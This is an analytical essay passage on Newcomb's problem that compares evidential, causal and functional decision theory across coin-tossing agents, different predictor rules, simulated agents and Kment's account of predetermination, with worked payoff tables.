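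In Newcomb's problem, the temporal cutoff argument is most likely to succeed when the agent chooses by tossing a coin after the prediction. A rational profile, a brain scan or a list of categories may be related to what she will later decide, but none of them is related to how the coin will land.

### Setting the odds

To randomize, an agent chooses a probability p of taking only one box, then uses a chance device to decide. For example, she could toss two fair coins and take both boxes if both coins land tails and one box otherwise, which makes p 0.75.

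Neal imagines that all participants randomize. Half of them set p at 0.8 and half at 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, and it forecasts the likelier act for each person. For 1,000 participants, this gives:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 400 | 100 | $1 million |
| p = 0.2 | 100 | 400 | Empty |

Of the 500 one-boxers, 400 find the million. Of the 500 two-boxers, 400 find the opaque box empty. The predictor's accuracy R is therefore 0.8 for both groups, and an outsider who saw only these totals would think this was an ordinary Newcomb problem.

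A participant who set p at 0.8 knows better. She can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that the million is there, whichever way the coin falls. Her choice of odds screens off the prediction from her act:

P(S1 | A1, p = 0.8) = P(S1 | A2, p = 0.8) = 1

The prediction is certainly right if the coin toss leads her to take one box and certainly wrong if it leads her to take both. Before the toss, she should still expect the prediction to be right with probability 0.8. Neal considers relaxing the conditions for a Newcomb problem to require only this.

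So the result of the toss is no evidence about the box, as the temporal cutoff argument requires, but her choice of odds is strong evidence about it. EDT and CDT disagree about the odds as they did about the boxes. According to EDT, setting p at 0.8 is worth $1,000,200 and setting it at 0.2 is worth only $800. CDT recommends 0.2 over 0.8, because the box is already full or empty and the lower odds bring in $600 more on average either way.

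The predictor can learn about her odds the way it learns about anything else she decides. She may have randomized her bluffs at poker for years, or told her friends how she would beat Newcomb's predictor with a coin. Her decision to toss and the toss itself both come after the data end. The decision may still be easy to foresee, but the toss has no connection with the data.

### What randomizing gains

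The gain depends on how the predictor treats people who randomize. These are the expected values under EDT for three possible rules, if the predictor always foresees the odds correctly:

| p | Forecasts the likelier act | Fills the box with probability p | Leaves it empty for anyone who randomizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | $1,000,200 | $800,200 | $200 |
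| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $510,490 | $490 |
| 0.2 | $800 | $200,800 | $800 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

CDT recommends p = 0 in every column, since each percentage point off the odds of one-boxing adds $10 whatever is in the box.

If the predictor forecasts the likelier act, EDT recommends one-boxing with a probability just above one half. The agent then gets the million and has almost an even chance of the extra $1,000, so her expected gain over plain one-boxing is up to $500. This small gain requires a predictor that can distinguish a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.49. Suppose its estimates of these probabilities contain a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. It will then mistake an agent at 0.51 for a probable two-boxer 42% of the time, and her expected payoff is about $580,000. She does best to one-box with a probability of about 0.71,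 for an expected $1,000,277.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, uses the rule in the middle column, on which the predictor fills the box with the agent's own probability p. Given p, the filling of the box and her toss are independent. She takes one box and finds the million with probability p², takes both and finds it with probability p(1 − p), and takes both and finds only the $1,000 with probability (1 − p)². The expected value is

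1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 1. When a commenter suggested that a coin flip would defeat the predictor, Aaronson replied that it can't foresee the flip but doesn't need to. It only has to know the odds. EDT then recommends one-boxing for certain and CDT recommends two-boxing for certain, so the original conflict returns.

Neal notes that a predictor following Aaronson's rule can be right as little as half the time, if everyone tosses a fair coin. This doesn't seem a serious drawback, because neither theory gives anyone a reason to toss a fair coin under that rule, and the predictor is always right about people who follow either theory's advice.

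Nozick's rule was harsher. In his original paper and in the comments Gardner printed, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the agent will base her choice on a random event. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, traces the rule to Newcomb. Under this rule, anyone whose toss the predictor foresees gets less than $1,000 on average, which is worse than being a predictable two-boxer. Even if the predictor missed most such people and filled the box according to their more likely choice, catching one in 2,000 would be enough to cancel the average gain of $490 from a toss with a 0.51 chance of one-boxing.

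Neal objects that the rule is arbitrary. Randomizing is a common strategy in games, and nobody would accept a version of the problem in which the predictor withheld the million from people who used logarithms while deciding. The objection is good, especially since Aaronson's rule makes randomizing unprofitable without singling out people who randomize.

### Doing what the coin says

Even under the rule that makes tossing profitable, a difficulty remains, because the agent may have reason to ignore the result. Suppose she has set p at 0.51, the predictor has foreseen this, and the result of the toss is that she should take one box. She knows that the million is there, so following the result would lose her $1,000 and gain her nothing. EDT and CDT both recommend ignoring it.

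Neal, discussing a different predictor, states the general requirement that it is rational to randomize only if you won't regret either result. If an agent tosses a coin with a 0.51 chance of "one box" but would overrule that result, she will always take both boxes, and a predictor who knows her well will have left the opaque box empty. Like the toxin drinker in Kavka's puzzle, she can't profit from a plan she expects to drop.

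She could avoid this by giving up the final decision. For instance, her last act could be to set the odds on a machine that tosses the coin and hands her whatever it selects. Neal thinks that participants in the standard problem have no reason to randomize, since the usual arguments favor one act or the other. But with such a machine and a predictor that forecasts the likelier act, a follower of EDT would expect to gain up to $500 by randomizing.

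### A toss that nobody could foresee

So far the predictor has known who would toss. Suppose instead that people get the idea of tossing a coin for reasons unconnected with the predictor's data. The predictor then makes the same forecast it would have made otherwise. If it forecasts one-boxing for half of all people, half of those who toss will find the million, whatever odds they set and however the coin lands.

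An agent like this has all the evidential independence claimed in the temporal cutoff argument. Tossing at 0.51 is worth $500,490 to her. But if the predictor is right about 90% of the people who don't toss, plain one-boxing is worth $900,000, so a follower of EDT should one-box without tossing. Tereza wanted to be unpredictable because Death uses its forecasts against her. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get rich because the forecast is accurate, so an agent who makes herself unpredictable gives up that advantage. A follower of CDT shouldn't toss the coin either, since taking both boxes outright is worth $510 more than tossing at 0.51.

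### Randomizing in the head

An agent with no coin might try to randomize by thinking. Neal suggests taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Few people know offhand whether their sum is even, so the answer seems as uncertain as a coin toss until they work it out.

But her phone number is probably years old, and it may well be in the predictor's data. A predictor that could foresee her method could add up the digits before she did. If it did, she would have an even chance of getting $1,000,000 or $1,000, so her method would be worth $500,500. A fair coin is worth the same under Aaronson's rule, but seeing it land would give her no evidence about what was in the box, whereas adding up the digits would tell her.

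Aaronson gives an example that is harder to predict. While the agent deliberates, her mind wanders to a summer camp counselor who once caught her hiding candy bars. She counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, the predictor would have to know which memory would come to her and which words she would pick out of it. Aaronson concludes that anyone who could reliably predict her choice could predict everything else about her.

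That follows only if the predictor has to be right about people who choose in this way. If such people are rare, the predictor can ignore them and still be right about 90% or even 99% of everyone. For a predictor with ordinary data, a choice made by counting the letters in a stray memory may be nearly as hard to predict as a coin toss. A predictor that could simulate the agent and her surroundings in enough detail might predict both.

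### When deliberation is like a coin

Deliberation can unintentionally become a kind of randomizing. Neal's example is Newcomb insurance, a variant of the problem from Ahmed's book. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the transparent box is empty, and after choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Suppose she plans to bet that it was wrong, which wins $75 if she is correct and loses $25 if she isn't. If she takes one box, she gets $75 in total, whatever the predictor forecast. If she takes both, she gets $175 if it forecast one box and loses $25 if it forecast two.

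If she follows CDT, she goes back and forth as Tereza did, because leaning towards either choice is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, which makes the other look better. Neal gives her a button that switches her provisional choice and a timer that stops at a moment she can't foresee. She keeps pressing the button, and her final choice depends on the exact timing, which a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could alter. Neal doubts that any predictor could forecast that choice without simulating her thoughts in detail.

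Neal expects such wavering to be rare in the standard problem, where taking both boxes looks better to a follower of CDT whichever choice she is inclined to make.

Even if everyone's deliberation involved real chance, it would also differ from a coin toss because the agent doesn't set the odds of reaching one conclusion or the other, and she usually has little idea what they are. When she tosses a coin, she knows the odds because she set them.

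Suppose that nobody in Neal's example tosses anything. Instead, half the participants have a character that leads them to one-box with probability 0.8, and half have one that leads them to one-box with probability 0.2. Chance determines what each participant concludes, within those odds. The predictor can tell which character each participant has, but the participants can't. As with the agents who were unsure of their rational profiles, each participant's conclusion is therefore evidence about the box. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing, even though no predictor could have known what any participant would conclude.

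As with the profiles, a very small difference between the odds is enough. Thinking for longer would therefore have the same effect as a coin toss only if it made people's odds almost equal or hid the differences from the predictor. It could easily do the opposite. Someone who chooses within ten seconds may be swayed by a passing mood that isn't recorded in any file, while someone who thinks for an hour has time to fall back on her usual ways of reasoning.

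## A predictor that simulates the agent

A scan of the agent's brain at noon contains none of her thoughts from the afternoon, so a predictor that has only the scan must estimate where those thoughts will lead. A predictor that can simulate her instead runs the scan forward on a fast computer, together with a copy of the room where she will sit, and sees which boxes the simulated agent takes. The simulation includes the same thinking she will do about the boxes, and it finishes before she starts.

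Step 4 of the temporal cutoff argument holds that the agent's present deliberation lies outside what the predictor tracked. This is at least partly true if the predictor used a rational profile, because the profile leaves open whether she will think of something new today. An accurate simulation, however, includes any new thought. If she comes up with a clever argument for two-boxing after forty minutes and acts on it, or switches to two-boxing at the last moment as planned, the simulated agent did the same, and the opaque box is empty.

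Yudkowsky describes such a predictor. Andy is an uploaded human, a person whose mind runs on a computer and can therefore be copied exactly. Experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., let the copy choose, fill the opaque box or leave it empty based on that choice, and then let Andy choose at 8 a.m. A recording tells Andy that the contents of the box are already settled. The copy hears the same recording, although the contents aren't settled at that point.

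### Knowing the predictor's data but not the answer

If a predictor uses categories, an agent who knows her category and the predictor's rule gets no further evidence from her act. Andy's predictor simulates him, so his act could still give him further evidence even if he had read the whole file that the experimenters copied at 7 a.m.

Yudkowsky explains why with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Someone inspects both and confirms that each is about to multiply 678 by 987. She hasn't worked out the product, but she knows that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks these equally likely. She should assign a probability of one half to both screens showing 669,186, because two working calculators will give the same answer. If the starting states of the calculators screened off one result from the other, she should assign one quarter instead.

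Andy's state at 7 a.m. causes both the copy's choice and his own, but it screens off one choice from the other only for someone who can work out which choice it leads to. In Hoang's model, an agent who has all the predictor's data can calculate the forecast. To work out the copy's choice, Andy would have to finish deliberating or find a shortcut to the same conclusion.

### Whether accurate prediction requires simulation

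Neal argues that a predictor could achieve near-perfect accuracy, such as 0.9999, only by simulating people's thoughts, not by using statistics about groups. The predictor would need detailed measurements of the agent's brain, perhaps down to single synapses, and it couldn't interpret them by comparison with brains it had studied before, because none would be similar enough. It would also have to simulate her surroundings, since her choice might depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation.

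If classical physics were true, a predictor could in principle measure and simulate all this to any precision. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A rougher copy might be good enough, but nobody knows. Neal suspects that it would be good enough for many people, but that others would still have a significant chance of choosing differently from their simulations.

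Yudkowsky thinks a predictor could often take shortcuts. The young Gauss, told to add the numbers from 1 to 100, got 5,050 without doing the additions one by one. Similarly, a predictor can ignore the color of the walls if it has no bearing on how Andy reasons. Yudkowsky adds that people with strong opinions about Newcomb's problem should be easy to predict, since a slight difference in the room's temperature won't change their minds.

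How accurate a predictor can be using shortcuts depends on how many people are close to undecided. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.9999 can guess at random about only one person in 5,000, the same limit that applied to the careful reasoners who escaped the gene-reading predictor. If a broken pencil could tip more people than that either way, Neal is probably right that this accuracy requires simulation. An accuracy of 0.99 might not require it, because it allows random guesses about one person in 50.

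### Not knowing whether one is the simulation

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of the agent is conscious and has thoughts just like hers. So while she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one.

The predictor has to keep the agent from knowing whether she is the simulation. In Yudkowsky's example, the real Andy is in a room with green walls and the simulated ones are in rooms of other colors. If they knew that green meant real, the simulated Andys could take one box and the real Andy both, and the simulations would no longer predict anything. Lewis suggested in 1979 that a predictor could make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and see what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described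 this without noticing that the person deliberating might be the replica.

If she is the simulation, her choice comes before the predictor fills the real box, and it determines whether the million goes in. These are the amounts that the real participant receives:

| | She is real, the simulation takes one box | She is real, the simulation takes both | She is simulated, the real person takes one box | She is simulated, the real person takes both |
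|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, but one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 in the last two, so neither act dominates. Let h be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that in either case she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. CDT then recommends one-boxing when

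h × $1,000,000 > (1 − h) × $1,000

which means that h is greater than 1/1001. Neal sets h at one half, since there are two of her and nothing tells her which she is. One-boxing is then better by $500,000 − $500, or $499,500.

This advantage doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because CDT counts only the effects of the agent's own choice. Under EDT the advantage is $999,000 × R, about twice as large if the predictor is accurate, because her choice is also evidence of what the other one does. If the agent and the simulation both take one box, their causal gains of $499,500 each add up to $999,000, the difference between a one-boxer's $1,000,000 and a two-boxer's $1,000.

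CDT's usual rule recommends taking one box here, because her act may cause the million to be there. If she is the simulation, the first step of the temporal cutoff argument, that the data end before her deliberation begins, is false. One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since she is supposed to know that the box is already full or empty. Neal accepts that as a possible reading, and says that it rules out any Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor.

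Neal also uses the result against EDT. Many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. If a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating the agent, CDT also recommends one-boxing in those cases. This may justify their choice, but it probably doesn't explain it, because most of them are impressed by the predictor's record and have never wondered whether they are simulated.

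### Consciousness and whose money she cares about

An agent who rejects functionalism may think that the simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like her but has no experiences. Since she knows that she has experiences, she can conclude that she is real. Then h is zero and CDT recommends two boxes, while EDT still recommends one, because the zombie's choice is still good evidence of hers. Neal would treat this predictor like one that uses categories.

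She has to be very sure of this, however. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that functionalism is true, and that if it is, she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation. Then h is 0.005, and CDT favors one-boxing by about $4,000. CDT recommends two-boxing only if her probability for functionalism is below about 0.2%.

The other assumption is that she would care about the real participant even if she were the simulation. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the simulated agent chooses, so a purely selfish simulated agent would gain nothing from either act. A selfish agent should therefore choose as if she were real, and EDT and CDT disagree in the usual way. Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her future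 self either.

That seems too quick. A person can care about her own future because she expects to live through it, and the simulation can't expect to live through the real participant's future. CDT places no limits on what people want, so it has to allow for agents who want money only for themselves. But CDT can recommend one-boxing even if she would care only slightly about the real participant. At h = 0.5, it does so if, as the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real participant more than a thousandth as much as she would value a dollar for herself as the real participant.

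### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go with the majority. Neal works out what happens with three, assuming that they differ only because participants randomize deliberately. Let p be the probability that each of the four, three simulated and one real, takes one box. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

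q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant can expect $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it exceeds $1,000,000 by eight cents.

A participant who doesn't know which of the four she is can reach the same figure. With probability 1/4 she is real, and one-boxing costs $1,000. With probability 3/4 she is a simulation, but her choice then matters only if the other two disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The two acts are equally good when

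3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = 1/4 × $1,000

and p = 0.99983 solves this equation, so she won't regret the result of her toss, whichever it is. With only one simulation, randomizing would gain nothing, because the box would contain the million with probability p, as under Aaronson's rule.

The equation has another solution, at about 0.00017, which is a problem for a follower of CDT. Suppose she is sure that the other three will take both boxes. If she is a simulation, she will be outvoted, and if she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $250 on average, and all four can settle on it, leaving the real participant with only $1,000. CDT's case for one-boxing is less secure with three simulations than with one, because a single simulation can't be outvoted.

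Neal takes the eight cents to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are the same person and necessarily make the same choice. The eight cents do show that the four can benefit from acting differently. But someone could hold that the four share a way of deciding that gives each the same odds of one-boxing. If the participant chose those odds for all four at once, she would choose 0.99983, and she would never settle on two-boxing.

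### Choosing for every instance of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a view of this kind, functional decision theory. It holds that an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, given that the procedure gives the same output wherever it runs. They say she has a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, because the predictor's model of her runs the same procedure. If she supposes that her procedure outputs one-boxing, she must also suppose that the predictor forecast one-boxing. If she supposes that it outputs two-boxing, she must suppose that the opaque box is probably empty.

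They argue that Susan should still smoke. The lesion does not simulate her decision, so whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision procedure, as the prediction in Newcomb's problem does. Functional decision theory therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion, a combination that neither CDT nor standard EDT recommends.

Functional decision theory's argument for one-boxing works even if the agent knows who she is and cares only about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who reason exactly alike. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting. It would do so even if a twin were unsure which one she was, because each wants the money for herself. Functional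 decision theory recommends cooperating, because the same reasoning will determine both choices.

The predictor also doesn't need to simulate the whole agent. If it can reproduce her decision procedure, the part of her reasoning that settles which boxes she takes, it can predict her choice even if it can't predict what she will doodle while she thinks. Her memories of the morning and the feel of the chair are not part of that procedure either. A defender of this view can therefore deny that the woman at the table controls the past, because her procedure ran earlier, in the predictor, and controlled what came after that run.

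Nothing that happened before the earliest instance of her procedure can depend on its output. So a lesion that formed before anyone had reasoned as she does can't depend on it, but the contents of a box filled a century ago can, if the predictor worked through her reasoning before filling it. The argument doesn't clearly apply to a predictor that uses only coarse data, such as height and place of birth, because such a predictor hasn't worked through her reasoning.

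It is harder to say whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure or a different one that usually agrees with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. In an earlier paper, Yudkowsky represents an approximate prediction with an arrow from the agent's computation to the predictor's, and admits that the reasoning for this is "somewhat ad-hoc". Without a better account, the theory is clearer about exact copies than about the file-reading and statistical predictors that someone could build.

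### The real chooser's box

A follower of CDT can accept the comparison with calculators and still insist that the real Andy's box is already full or empty at 8 a.m. The two calculators agree because both multiply the same numbers correctly. If someone changed a digit on the screen of the one in Mongolia, the one on Neptune would still show the right answer.

Yudkowsky replies with the story of Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to contain the million. When Bob's own turn comes, he assumes the box is empty and would still be empty if he took only that box. Yudkowsky objects that Bob is imagining the same computation giving two different answers, and asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

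Bob can answer that he doesn't expect this to happen. He agrees that if he does take one box, he will probably find the million. He is asking, as CDT requires, what he would get if only his act and its effects were different. With an exact, deterministic simulation, though, the situation he imagines is impossible given the laws of nature and the state from which he and the simulation both started. On Lewis's account of "would", Bob can still consider that situation by supposing a small breach of those laws just before the act.

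The causal reply also has a practical limit. It tells an agent who knows she is real to take both boxes, but Neal's participant doesn't know whether she is real. If someone stamped the real participant's hand after the simulation had finished, and everyone knew that only she would have a stamp, CDT would recommend that she take both boxes. But the simulated participant would have had no stamp, so the simulation might no longer be a good guide to the real participant's choice.

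### Whether the past determines the act

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that whether an agent should follow CDT or EDT depends on how confident she is that her act is predetermined. A fact is unaffected if her decision plays no part in causing it, as with the past and the laws of nature. Kment holds that she should evaluate each act by assuming that the unaffected facts leave it possible. She should follow CDT if she is certain that these facts don't determine what she will do, and EDT if she is certain that they do, because assuming that an act is possible is then the same as assuming that she performs it. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two theories' evaluations.

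Ahmed devised a bet that supports this. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature guarantee that she will keep it down. If they do, raising it pays $10 and keeping it down pays $1. If they don't, raising it costs her $1 and keeping it down costs her $10. Raising it is better by $9 in each case, so CDT as usually understood recommends raising it. But if she raises it, the past can't have guaranteed that she wouldn't, so she is certain to lose $1. If she keeps it down, she is certain to win $1. Kment concludes that she should keep it down, and that dominance arguments can fail when the agent thinks the past determines her act.

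Similarly, if Andy knows that the state copied at 7 a.m. and the program together determine the choice at 8 a.m., then on Kment's account he should take one box, even if he is sure he is not the simulation. An agent who is certain of determinism should also take one box when the predictor uses a brain scan or a list of categories instead of a simulation, provided that her act is good evidence of the predictor's forecast.

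Kment discusses an awkward consequence of the account. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that the past determines her act, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that the past makes one act 99.99% likely, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Kment replies that this jump in values is unsurprising. In the first case, she can infer from the assumption that one-boxing is possible that she will one-box. In the second, she can infer nothing from it, because both acts are possible anyway. This explains the source of the jump, but it is still hard to believe that a one-in-10,000 chance of acting otherwise should matter so much.

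Few people are certain either way, so the weighted average will usually apply. Let d be the agent's probability that the past determines her act, and suppose she is equally inclined towards each choice. Assuming that one-boxing is possible rules out half of the cases in which the past determines her act, so EDT's values get a weight of

w = d / (2 − d)

With the same figures, one-boxing is better when $979,000 × w is greater than $1,000 × (1 − w), which requires d to be above about 0.2%. So on Kment's account, an agent who gives determinism even a 1% chance should take one box, whether or not anyone has simulated her.
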